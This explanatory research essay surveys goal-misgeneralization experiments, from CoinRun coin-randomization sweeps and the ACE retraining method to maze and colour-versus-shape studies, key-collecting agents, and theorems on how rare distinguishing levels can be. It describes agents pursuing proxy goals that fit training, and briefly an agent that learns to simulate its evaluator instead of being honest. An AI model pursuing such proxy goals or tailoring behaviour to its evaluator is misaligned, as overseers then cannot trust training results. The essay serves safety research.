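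## Randomizing the coin in a small share of training levels

The agents in the previous section saw a misplaced coin only during testing. Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin's position randomized in some of the training levels, from zero to about 20% of them. Randomizing it in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced this further.

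### The sweep from 0% to 20%

Each agent in the series trained on a different mixture of levels. The coin was at the right-hand end in most levels and in a random place the character could reach in the rest. The paper's standard settings are 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of PPO. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin's position was always random.

The researchers published the results as a graph. Forum user adamShimi, commenting on the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, read that post's version of the graph as showing that moving the coin in 2% of training levels cut the failure to about a third of its original frequency. So 2% did not eliminate the failure, which fits the researchers' remark that more randomization helps. They tested no share between zero and 2%, so the results don't show whether 1% or 0.1% would have been enough.

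Langosco and colleagues describe the sweep as the one exception to their rule of keeping the test environment out of training. An agent trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels has already seen about 2,000 levels like those in the test. The sweep therefore measures how well an agent learns from a rare case, while the fixed-coin experiment measured what an agent does in a case it has never seen.

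The 2021 version of the paper compares the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent to work out what reward it is pursuing. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, but the observer can rule some out by watching the agent in a different environment. Similarly, several goals could explain the attempts and rewards in an agent's training history, and levels that distinguish between those goals provide evidence against the proxy goal.

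### Two failures scored on different levels

As in the fixed-coin test, the researchers counted capability failures separately from attempts in which the agent reached the end without the coin. The 2021 post and the 2022 paper describe the scoring differently:

| Outcome | Levels used, 2021 post | Levels used, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Coin always in a random place | Training levels, with the coin typically at the end |
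| Goal misgeneralization | Coin always in a random place | Coin always in a random place |

According to the 2022 description, the two percentages come from different levels, so adding them does not give the share of altered levels in which the agent missed the coin. An agent that dies on an altered level before reaching the end appears in neither count. The rate of goal misgeneralization could therefore, in principle, fall because agents die more often before reaching the end.

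adamShimi noticed that capability failures became more frequent in the 2021 graph as the share of moved coins rose. The comment suggested that a few moved coins might teach an agent that it has to do something more complicated than go right, before it is competent enough to do it.

If the researchers did score these failures on altered levels, the explanation may be simpler. An agent that runs past the coin and reaches the end counts as a goal failure. If more training leads it to jump for the coin and the agent lands on an enemy, the same level counts as a capability failure, even though the agent is no worse at jumping. Reaching a coin on a ledge can also be harder than running past it.

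If the failures came from training levels, as the 2022 paper describes, a rise would instead mean that the agents had become slightly worse at the ordinary game, perhaps because they had more to learn in the same number of steps. Neither explanation accounts for the main result by itself, since the researchers report that the agents learned to pursue the coin.

### How a loss of 0.09 points can change the goal

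An agent that ignores the coin loses surprisingly little reward when 98% of levels still have the coin at the end. The following calculation illustrates this with rounded numbers.

Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels. Suppose that an agent that always goes right touches a moved coin by accident 55% of the time, close to the 55.5% that Armstrong and colleagues measured for their right-moving routine. It misses the coin in the other 45%, or 900 levels. If the agent gets the coin in every other level, its average loss per level is

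0.02 × 0.45 × 10 points = 0.09 points

out of a possible 10. The agent would average 9.91. Dying in 2% of ordinary levels would cost it 0.2 points, more than twice as much, so a researcher who watched only the average reward would have trouble noticing that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

The agent still meets moved coins often enough to learn from them. OpenAI reported an average of 100 steps per attempt in the original game. If ordinary attempts here take that long, and the agent stays at the end wall until the 1,000-step timeout whenever it misses a moved coin, a thousand attempts take about 108,000 steps. A training run of 200 million steps then contains about 1.85 million attempts. About 37,000 of those involve a moved coin, or 18 for each of the 2,000 levels.

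In Langosco and colleagues' set-up, PPO updates the network after every 65,536 steps. At these rates, those steps cover about 600 attempts. The coin is moved in a dozen of them, and the agent misses it in five or six. Few levels therefore provide evidence against going right, but almost every update includes some.

Failed attempts also last longer. In this example they make up 0.9% of attempts but about 8% of the steps PPO learns from. Once the agent starts to collect the moved coins, its attempts get shorter and no longer take up a disproportionate share of the steps.

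The reward at stake in a single level can also be much larger than the average suggests. Suppose a coin is on a ledge just above the character, and the critic predicts 9 points because the character usually finishes levels from similar positions. If the agent happens to jump and touch the coin, it gets 10 points at once, more than predicted, so PPO makes the jump more likely in similar pictures. If it runs past the coin, it gets no points.

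The penalty for running past the coin takes longer to have an effect. The agent reaches the wall dozens of steps after passing the coin, and at first the critic doesn't predict a bad result there. After enough failures, the critic can learn to predict little reward when the end wall is in view without a coin, and to lower its prediction as a coin disappears behind the character. The actions that led past the coin then turn out worse than predicted soon after the agent takes them.

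This works less well for a coin far from the end. These agents have no memory, so once the coin is off screen, the image looks like one from an ordinary level and the critic's prediction rises again. Much of the learning for such coins would have to come from the agent touching them by chance, which happens throughout training because PPO samples its actions.

The other 98,000 levels do little to reverse what the agent learns from the 2,000. Both goals earn the same reward in those levels, so the agent never earns more by ignoring the coin. Small changes in one direction can therefore add up over thousands of updates, whereas with memorized cues the updates conflicted.

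This account follows from how PPO works, but it shows only that 2% can be enough, not that a small share will correct any proxy goal. An agent that loses 0.09 points per level might not change if the proxy is much easier to learn or if the agent rarely tries the better behaviour by chance. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was no longer always there. Later experiments in other games tested shares far below 2%.

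### DeepMind's test with a wider range of positions

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different algorithm and network for their 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*. They varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, whereas Langosco and colleagues had varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin.

The researchers set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, then dropped it from above until it landed on something solid. For each range, they chose a starting point, such as 80%, and placed the coin at random between there and the end, in steps of 10%. A range that covers the rightmost 20% thus has three possible positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%.

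The researchers trained the agents with V-MPO, an algorithm that, like PPO, learns from recent play by the current policy. The agents' network included an LSTM, so they could remember what had left the screen. The researchers trained agents from ten random seeds and kept the version of each that earned the highest average reward in periodic checks during training. They averaged the results over 1,000 episodes on levels outside the training set.

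When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, these agents also ran past coins placed elsewhere. They earned nearly the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible, so they probably collected coins only by accident.

This replication makes two other explanations of the original failure less likely. One is that the agent had no memory of a coin it had passed, so it couldn't return to it. DeepMind's agents had a memory and still ran past the coin. The other is that 100,000 training levels were too few. DeepMind drew its training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, and the agents still learned to go to the end of the level.

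Widening the coin's range to the rightmost 20% of the level corrected the agents' goal. They went on to collect the coin anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never appeared in training. The paper's companion web page has videos of such an agent collecting coins in different places while dodging monsters and obstacles. Some videos were hand-picked and others were chosen at random.

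The two experiments vary the coin in ways that are easy to confuse, because both have a small percentage in the headline result.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | How many levels had a moved coin | How far from the end the coin could be |
| Setting in the main result | 2% of levels | Rightmost 20% of each level |
| Levels with the coin short of the end | About 2% | About two-thirds |
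| Possible places for a moved coin | Anywhere accessible | 80% or 90% of the way along |
| Places used in the test | The same as for moved coins in training | Mostly outside the training range |

In DeepMind's 20% setting, the coin was short of the end in most levels. If an agent that goes right also missed 45% of these coins, it would lose about 3 points out of 10 on average, more than thirty times the loss in the 2% example. The real figure could be quite different, because a coin dropped onto the ground from above may be easier to hit by accident than one placed anywhere accessible. Either way, ignoring the coin meant losing a lot of reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about how rare moved coins can be.

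DeepMind's result does show, as the 2% result can't, that an agent can learn to seek coins in one part of a level and then seek them in other parts. Langosco and colleagues' agents had met coins all over the level, so they could in principle have learned a separate habit for each kind of place. DeepMind's agents had no practice with a coin near the start.

The step from the last fifth of a level to the rest may be smaller than it sounds, though. The view moves with the character, so a coin two platforms ahead appears in the same part of the picture anywhere in the level. An agent that has learned to approach a nearby coin therefore needs no new skill to do it earlier in the level. Moving the coin a short way from the end also lets the agent see coins behind it, which never happens under the default rules. This may be why a fairly narrow range was enough.

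### Aligned AI's attempt without rewards in the altered levels

In both experiments, the agents were rewarded during training for reaching moved coins. A designer can set this up only after noticing that the coin is always in the same place. Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal with altered levels that gave the agent no reward, which produced the retrained agent mentioned in the previous section. Two of the five authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, worked for the company Aligned AI, which calls its method the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

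The agent first trained in the usual way, on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The method then worked as follows:

1. The agent explored 50 altered levels, moving mainly right, and saved the pictures from the first 50 steps of each.
2. ACE compared these pictures with rewarded and unrewarded moments from the original training. Each example combined two successive pictures, to show how the character was moving, with a grey bar whose shade indicated the action.
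3. ACE produced the two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin, which both fitted the original training.
4. A person looked at two pictures, one that scored highly under each candidate, and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent practised on altered levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate in place of the game's reward.

ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues describe only its general approach, diversification. Diversification methods search for several explanations that agree on the labelled examples but depend on different features. In one published method, a network makes several predictions at once, and training penalizes it if its predictions on a set of unlabelled examples carry the same information. Altered CoinRun levels suit this approach because they include pictures of a coin without the end wall,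 and those pictures score differently under the two explanations.

The researchers also tested an agent that received no human choice. It tried to maximize the average of the two candidate rewards, so it had a reason both to get the coin and to reach the end. They call this version prudent. The table compares its score with the two given earlier:

| Agent | Information from altered levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
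|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Pictures, without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with a human choice | Pictures, without rewards, and one choice between two of them | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement. They first subtract the 55.50% that their right-moving routine achieved, which leaves 3.63 percentage points for the standard agent and 16.20 for the ACE agent. Without that subtraction, the ACE agent got 71.70% of the coins and the standard agent 59.13%, so the ACE agent got about a fifth more. The gain of 12.57 points equals about three in ten of the coins the standard agent missed.

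The agent's behaviour changed as well as its score. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another level, where the coin was close to some monsters, the standard agent stayed on the left and never got past them. The ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the episode before the monsters could reach the agent. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the standard agent's result there would count as a capability failure because it got stuck, yet an agent with a different goal could finish the level easily. The distinction between the two kinds of failure therefore depends partly on what the agent is trying to reach.

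The short retraining also suggests that the standard agent already had most of the skills it needed, since the 100,000 steps were only 0.05% of the 200 million in the original training. This matters because *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, uses a stricter definition than Langosco and colleagues do. It counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if a small amount of further tuning would enable the system to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, it counts the failure as one of capability.

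Armstrong and colleagues say that their method uses no new reward information in the new environment. It does not use the game's reward there, but its best result depended on a person who knew that the coin was the goal choosing between two pictures. That choice conveys only one bit of information, but it is the information that the original training lacked. Without it, the prudent agent's gain over the standard agent was about half as large. The researchers expect a later version to make the choice itself, but they did not demonstrate this.

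The method also needs access to the new situation before the agent has to perform in it. The 50 levels already had the coin in random places, and the agent practised on more levels of that kind. This takes less work than providing rewards for 2,000 altered levels, but it doesn't help with a change nobody has seen yet.

The paper's title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates its evidence. The researchers tested only one game, in which two simple explanations fit the training levels and a person can tell them apart at a glance. They also did not compare their best agent with one trained on the same levels for 100,000 steps with the game's real reward. That comparison would have shown how many coins the agent missed because of the estimated reward and how many it missed because they were hard to reach.

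## Mazes, colours and keys: which proxy goals form

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to correct most of the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on altered versions of two Procgen maze games, where other proxy goals formed and at least one was harder to remove. Later studies of similar mazes found that an agent can pursue two goals at once, and that its preferences can depend on the random seed or on what it learned first.

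### Cheese in the corner

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which is normally in a random place. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze and left the layouts random. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

They then trained a series of agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the top right corner. The region's sides ranged from 1 to 16 squares. In the largest mazes, which are 25 × 25, a region of size 5 covers 4% of the maze and one of size 16 covers 41%.

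Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

One likely reason for the contrast with CoinRun is that the two experiments penalized different strategies. In the 2% experiment, a moved coin could be anywhere the character could reach, so any rule based on location sometimes lost the full reward. In the maze experiment, the cheese was never far from the corner. An agent that always stopped at the corner square would often miss it, but one that went to the corner and then looked nearby would get it every time. Training gave that second agent no reason to search the rest of the maze.

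This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's CoinRun agents also trained with the coin only in the last fifth of the level, and they still collected coins everywhere. The difference may come from what the agents see. CoinRun's view moves with the character, whereas the maze agent sees the whole maze in a fixed picture. Cheese at the bottom right therefore appears in a part of the picture where the agent never saw cheese in training.

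The cheese is also tiny, since each square of a 25 × 25 maze is only two or three pixels wide in the 64 × 64 image, while the corner is always in the same direction from the start. Going up and right may therefore be much easier to learn than finding the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. For a closer comparison with CoinRun, researchers could put the cheese anywhere in a small share of mazes and in the corner in the rest, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues later did in a simpler gridworld.

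### An agent that pursues both the corner and the cheese

The agents in the middle of the sweep were neither pure corner-seekers nor pure cheese-seekers. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the agent trained with a region of size 5, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights.

They tested the agent on mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They left out mazes with cheese inside the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent got the cheese 71.4% of the time. It could rarely have done so by accident, since the cheese was not on the way to the corner.

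Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. They used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Together, the distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would get the cheese. This is about two-fifths fewer errors, so the agent was not just choosing randomly between two goals.

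The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two distances lowered it by less than a percentage point. The agent tended to go to the cheese, especially when the cheese was near its usual place.

Mini and colleagues suspect that cheese attracts the agent partly by being close in a straight line, though they are less confident about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps. Such an effect would be strange, because the agent can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps would matter if it maximized discounted reward.

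They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

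Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often drew the agent to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

Mini and colleagues also weakened the attraction to cheese without removing the attraction to the corner. They recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference from the activations throughout the attempt. The agent then usually ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. A similar edit, based on mazes with and without a path to the extreme top right, made the agent more likely to go there, and the two edits also worked in combination.

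The evidence for a separate corner goal is weaker than for a cheese goal. Adding the corner edit strengthened corner-seeking, but subtracting it did not weaken it. An earlier forum post on the same network, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), cautions that the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". In some mazes the agent went to neither. A student project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, suggests that the failure may come from particular channels that don't work reliably in unfamiliar mazes. If so, some of the apparent preference for the corner could be a failure to register the cheese.

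Mini and colleagues also looked briefly at the other agents. Those trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. Those trained with sizes 3 to 15 were all less likely to pursue cheese that was further from the corner. Widening the region therefore added a preference for cheese, but location still influenced the agents.

### A yellow gem or a red line

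Location can't explain every proxy goal. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, placed randomly in each training maze. They then tested the agent in mazes where it had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape.

The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The researchers left out trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Choosing the gem counts as goal misgeneralization if the designer rewarded a yellow line to make the agent seek lines, but not if the aim was to make it seek yellow objects.

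Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line disappear completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent often couldn't see the red line, so the 89% figure is weak evidence that it preferred colour to shape.

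Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which both objects were always large enough to see. Every maze was 5 × 5 and had no dead ends, and the objects came in pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let the researchers train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but many of the same agents chose a green line over the yellow gem.

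The explanation lies in how the picture encodes colour. The network receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either grid. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Line | Line |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
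| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green grid therefore detects only the gem, so it goes there and seems to prefer colour. If the line is green, the same agent detects both objects, and the line looks exactly like the one it trained on, so it goes to the line and seems to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red grid goes to the line when the line is red and to the gem when the line is green.

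Both grids work equally well in training on a black background, so the random seed can determine which one an agent uses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The results for red and green lines had differed more with the game's usual textured backgrounds, probably because the textures contain uneven amounts of each colour.

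The colour-grid explanation explains only part of the behaviour. Across agents, the preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape too.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red grid. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. About half pursued the gem, even though the yellow line is identical to the training object in the red grid. The researchers had no explanation for this.

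Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed this preference.

### Shape, colour and the order of training

An experiment with more objects produced different results for colour and shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They used three colours and four shapes, making 12 objects, and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, either red or black, producing another 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

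Brown and Young tested all 108 agents on pairs of objects. They added one new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training had taught these agents to reach one object at a time, so nothing guaranteed that their choices between two objects would be consistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. The probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is then

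1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the two scores. A lead of 200 points, for example, means that the agent chooses A about 76% of the time. The researchers calculated an agent's scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The scores picked out the preferred object in 89.7% of those pairs, leaving out near-ties. This average also covers 190 further agents whose training included distractors, objects that earned no reward.

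On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the preference for shape depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

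The result therefore doesn't contradict the one from Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Neither study supports a general rule that agents learn colours over shapes, or the reverse, since the preference depends on the particular objects, the picture and the network. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not measure how much the seed affected the result for a given history. They argue that averaging over many similar histories partly makes up for this.

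The order of training mattered too. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the second stage had no distractors, blue diamonds never appeared, so the old preference never reduced the agent's reward and survived for the same reason that going right did in CoinRun.

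When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second object's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Going to red objects already earned the reward, so the agent had little need to learn about crosses in the second stage.

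### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, uses a simple model to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. The model replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

The model gives each object a value:

v = φ · Sw

Here φ lists the object's colour and shape, w contains the ten numbers, and the table S controls how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how strongly learning about one feature affects another. If an object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Each stage of training raises the value of the goal object towards a fixed target, and the next stage starts from the previous stage's final numbers.

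A simplified example shows why early preferences persist. Suppose an agent values an object by adding the values of its colour and shape. The target value is 2, every feature starts at zero, and the agent learns about all features equally fast, so training divides any shortfall equally between colour and shape.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
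| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A red cross already has a value of 1 after training on the red diamond, because it is red. The second stage has to add only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The value of diamonds stays the same because no diamond appears in that stage. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes.

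In the real model, the agent learns about some features faster than others. With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to crosses as to red, and training on a red diamond adds about a quarter more value to red than to diamonds. This matches the difference between the two agents described above.

Brown and Young fitted one model with 57 parameters to all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when they recalculated the preferences without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. They also held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, and the model's predictions were almost as accurate for these as for the histories used to fit it.

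A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training did much worse than the full model, which supports the finding that early goals persist. But a version that included both stages and ignored their order did nearly as well as the full model. Order can matter a lot for a particular pair of objects, but it explained little of the overall variation. The study covers only one kind of network, one algorithm and at most two stages of training.

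### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen's Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent collects keys and uses up one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so the agent needs keys to earn it, whereas the corner and the colour yellow just happened to coincide with the reward.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where it needed at most half of the keys. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the detour only delayed its reward. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there instead of opening the remaining chests.

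PPO can turn a useful step into a goal because its critic predicts future reward. Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. Every key can open a chest, so picking one up makes future reward more likely. The critic learns to predict more reward when the agent has another key, and PPO then strengthens the actions that led to the key, even before the agent opens a chest.

In a test maze with six keys and three chests, only three keys are useful. But collecting keys and opening chests along the way was a good strategy in every training maze. The agent had never been in a maze where extra keys had no use, so it did not learn to stop collecting them.

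Langosco and colleagues suggest that such proxies form partly because they are denser than the intended goal, so the agent gets evidence of progress more often. They compare this with evolution, which favours organisms that leave many descendants but produced humans who care more directly about food and love. An agent with limited experience can earn more of the intended reward by pursuing such a proxy than by pursuing the reward itself.

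*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports similar behaviour in the ordinary Heist game. The agent trained on unlimited levels with between zero and three keys. It had to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red before it could reach the gem, and every key in a level was needed to open a lock.

The agent was then tested in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where the three keys and the gem were in separate arms. It could have gone straight to the gem, the only object that earned a reward, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. As in Keys and Chests, the agent had never trained on a level with a useless key. Training levels with more keys than chests, or with keys but no locks, would be distinguishing levels for these goals, because an agent that collected every key would get its reward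 later or not at all.

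## How rare distinguishing levels can be before the proxy goal wins

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how rare distinguishing levels can be before an agent stops learning from them. In three maze games, they tried shares of distinguishing levels as low as one in 100,000, far below CoinRun's 2%. When the training method chose levels at random, agents needed between about 1% and 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal. They usually needed far fewer when the method picked out levels on which they were doing badly. Two theorems help to explain the difference.

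### Defining a distinguishing level

The formal definition compares a policy's expected returns under two goals, the intended goal and the proxy goal. Each goal is a reward function. The expected return V(π, θ) is the average total discounted reward that policy π collects on level θ. A policy is optimal for a goal on a level if no other policy has a higher expected return for that goal on that level.

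- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the intended goal.

The constant C sets how large the loss from pursuing the proxy goal has to be before a level counts as distinguishing. If C is zero, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. If C is larger, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there causes a loss, but not one larger than C.

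In the earlier example, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese but may have learned to go to the top left corner. Most levels with the cheese away from that corner are distinguishing. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores zero, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

A level counts as distinguishing if even one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses reward. Suppose the cheese blocks the only passage to the corner. Touching the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse can never reach the corner, and every policy is equally good at the proxy goal. One such policy is to stand still, which never earns the reward for reaching the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse heading for the corner would run into the cheese. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues' full name for such levels includes the word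 "possibly".

α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. In the fixed-coin CoinRun experiment, α was exactly zero.

### Why ordinary training can overlook rare levels

Ordinary training optimizes a policy for average return over randomly drawn levels. No real training run finds the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the maximum. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

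Their first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the best on the training levels pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls more than β × C short of the best possible return there. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. On each C-distinguishing level, the policy does something that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than C. On every other level, it also does something optimal for the proxy goal.
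2. On non-distinguishing training levels it loses nothing, by definition.
3. On a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1. Such levels make up a share α of training, so its average loss there is at most α, which is no more than ε.
4. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than β × C.

For example, suppose α is 1%, ε is 2%, C is 0.8 and β is 100%. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, within the tolerance of 0.02, but more than 0.8 in deployment.

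Step 3 allows for the worst case, in which an agent with the proxy goal loses all the reward on every distinguishing level. The actual loss is α multiplied by the average loss on those levels. In the CoinRun calculation above, an agent that always ran right lost 0.09 points out of 10 when 2% of the coins were moved, or 0.009 on the normalized scale. That is within a tolerance of 0.01, even though α is 0.02. The proxy goal can therefore still be good enough when α is larger than ε.

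A smaller share doesn't mean that the agent will learn the proxy goal, either. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Many other policies are also within ε of the best, including one that gets the cheese on every level and one that gets it on every distinguishing level but sometimes gets lost on ordinary ones. The policy that training finds depends on the network and the algorithm, which the theorem doesn't take into account. Nobody knows ε in advance either, so the theorem can't give a safe percentage of distinguishing levels for a particular game.

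When α is zero, even perfect training can't rule out the proxy goal, because pursuing it loses no reward during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general lemma, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. The paper applies this lemma to honesty. An agent that learns from an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

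### When a simpler policy beats a better one

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analysed which policies an idealized learner favours. The learner assigns probabilities to all possible settings of a network's weights and updates those probabilities as it sees more attempts. It trades performance against complexity, measured by λ, which is lower when a larger volume of nearby weight settings performs about equally well.

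Suppose a simple policy has an average return lower by ΔG than that of a more complex one, and a complexity lower by Δλ. The learner then prefers the simple policy until it has seen n attempts, where

n / log n = Δλ / ΔG

With a complexity difference of 200, the learner drops the proxy goal after about 20,000 attempts if that goal's average loss is 0.1 per attempt, and after about 250,000 if it is 0.01. The average loss is proportional to the share of distinguishing levels, so in this example the learner needs about twelve times as much experience when those levels are ten times as rare. On this account, the share affects how long the proxy goal lasts, and whether it survives depends on when training stops.

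Elliott and colleagues then trained real networks on a simplified cheese game, an 11 × 11 grid without inner walls. In one typical run, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of levels and in the top left corner in the rest. The agent went through three stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way.
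3. It went straight to the cheese.

In 25 runs with these settings, the estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. An agent whose training had stopped in the second stage would have headed for the corner, even though the cheese was elsewhere in most of its training levels.

The experiment supports only the general outline of the theory. The researchers have not worked out how closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner, and they used a simpler algorithm than PPO. The shares they report, from 40% to 70%, are also much larger than those in the CoinRun experiment.

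### Minimizing the worst-case regret

A different training objective can stop rare levels from being negligible. Expected regret is how far a policy's expected return on a level falls short of the best achievable there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that ignores reachable cheese has a regret close to 1. On a level where the mouse can't reach the cheese, its regret is 0, because no policy could do better.

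Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the policy that minimizes the largest expected regret that any mixture of levels could produce. We can picture an adversary that picks the levels on which the current policy falls furthest short. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep presenting levels with the cheese away from the corner, even if only one in a million randomly sampled levels is like that.

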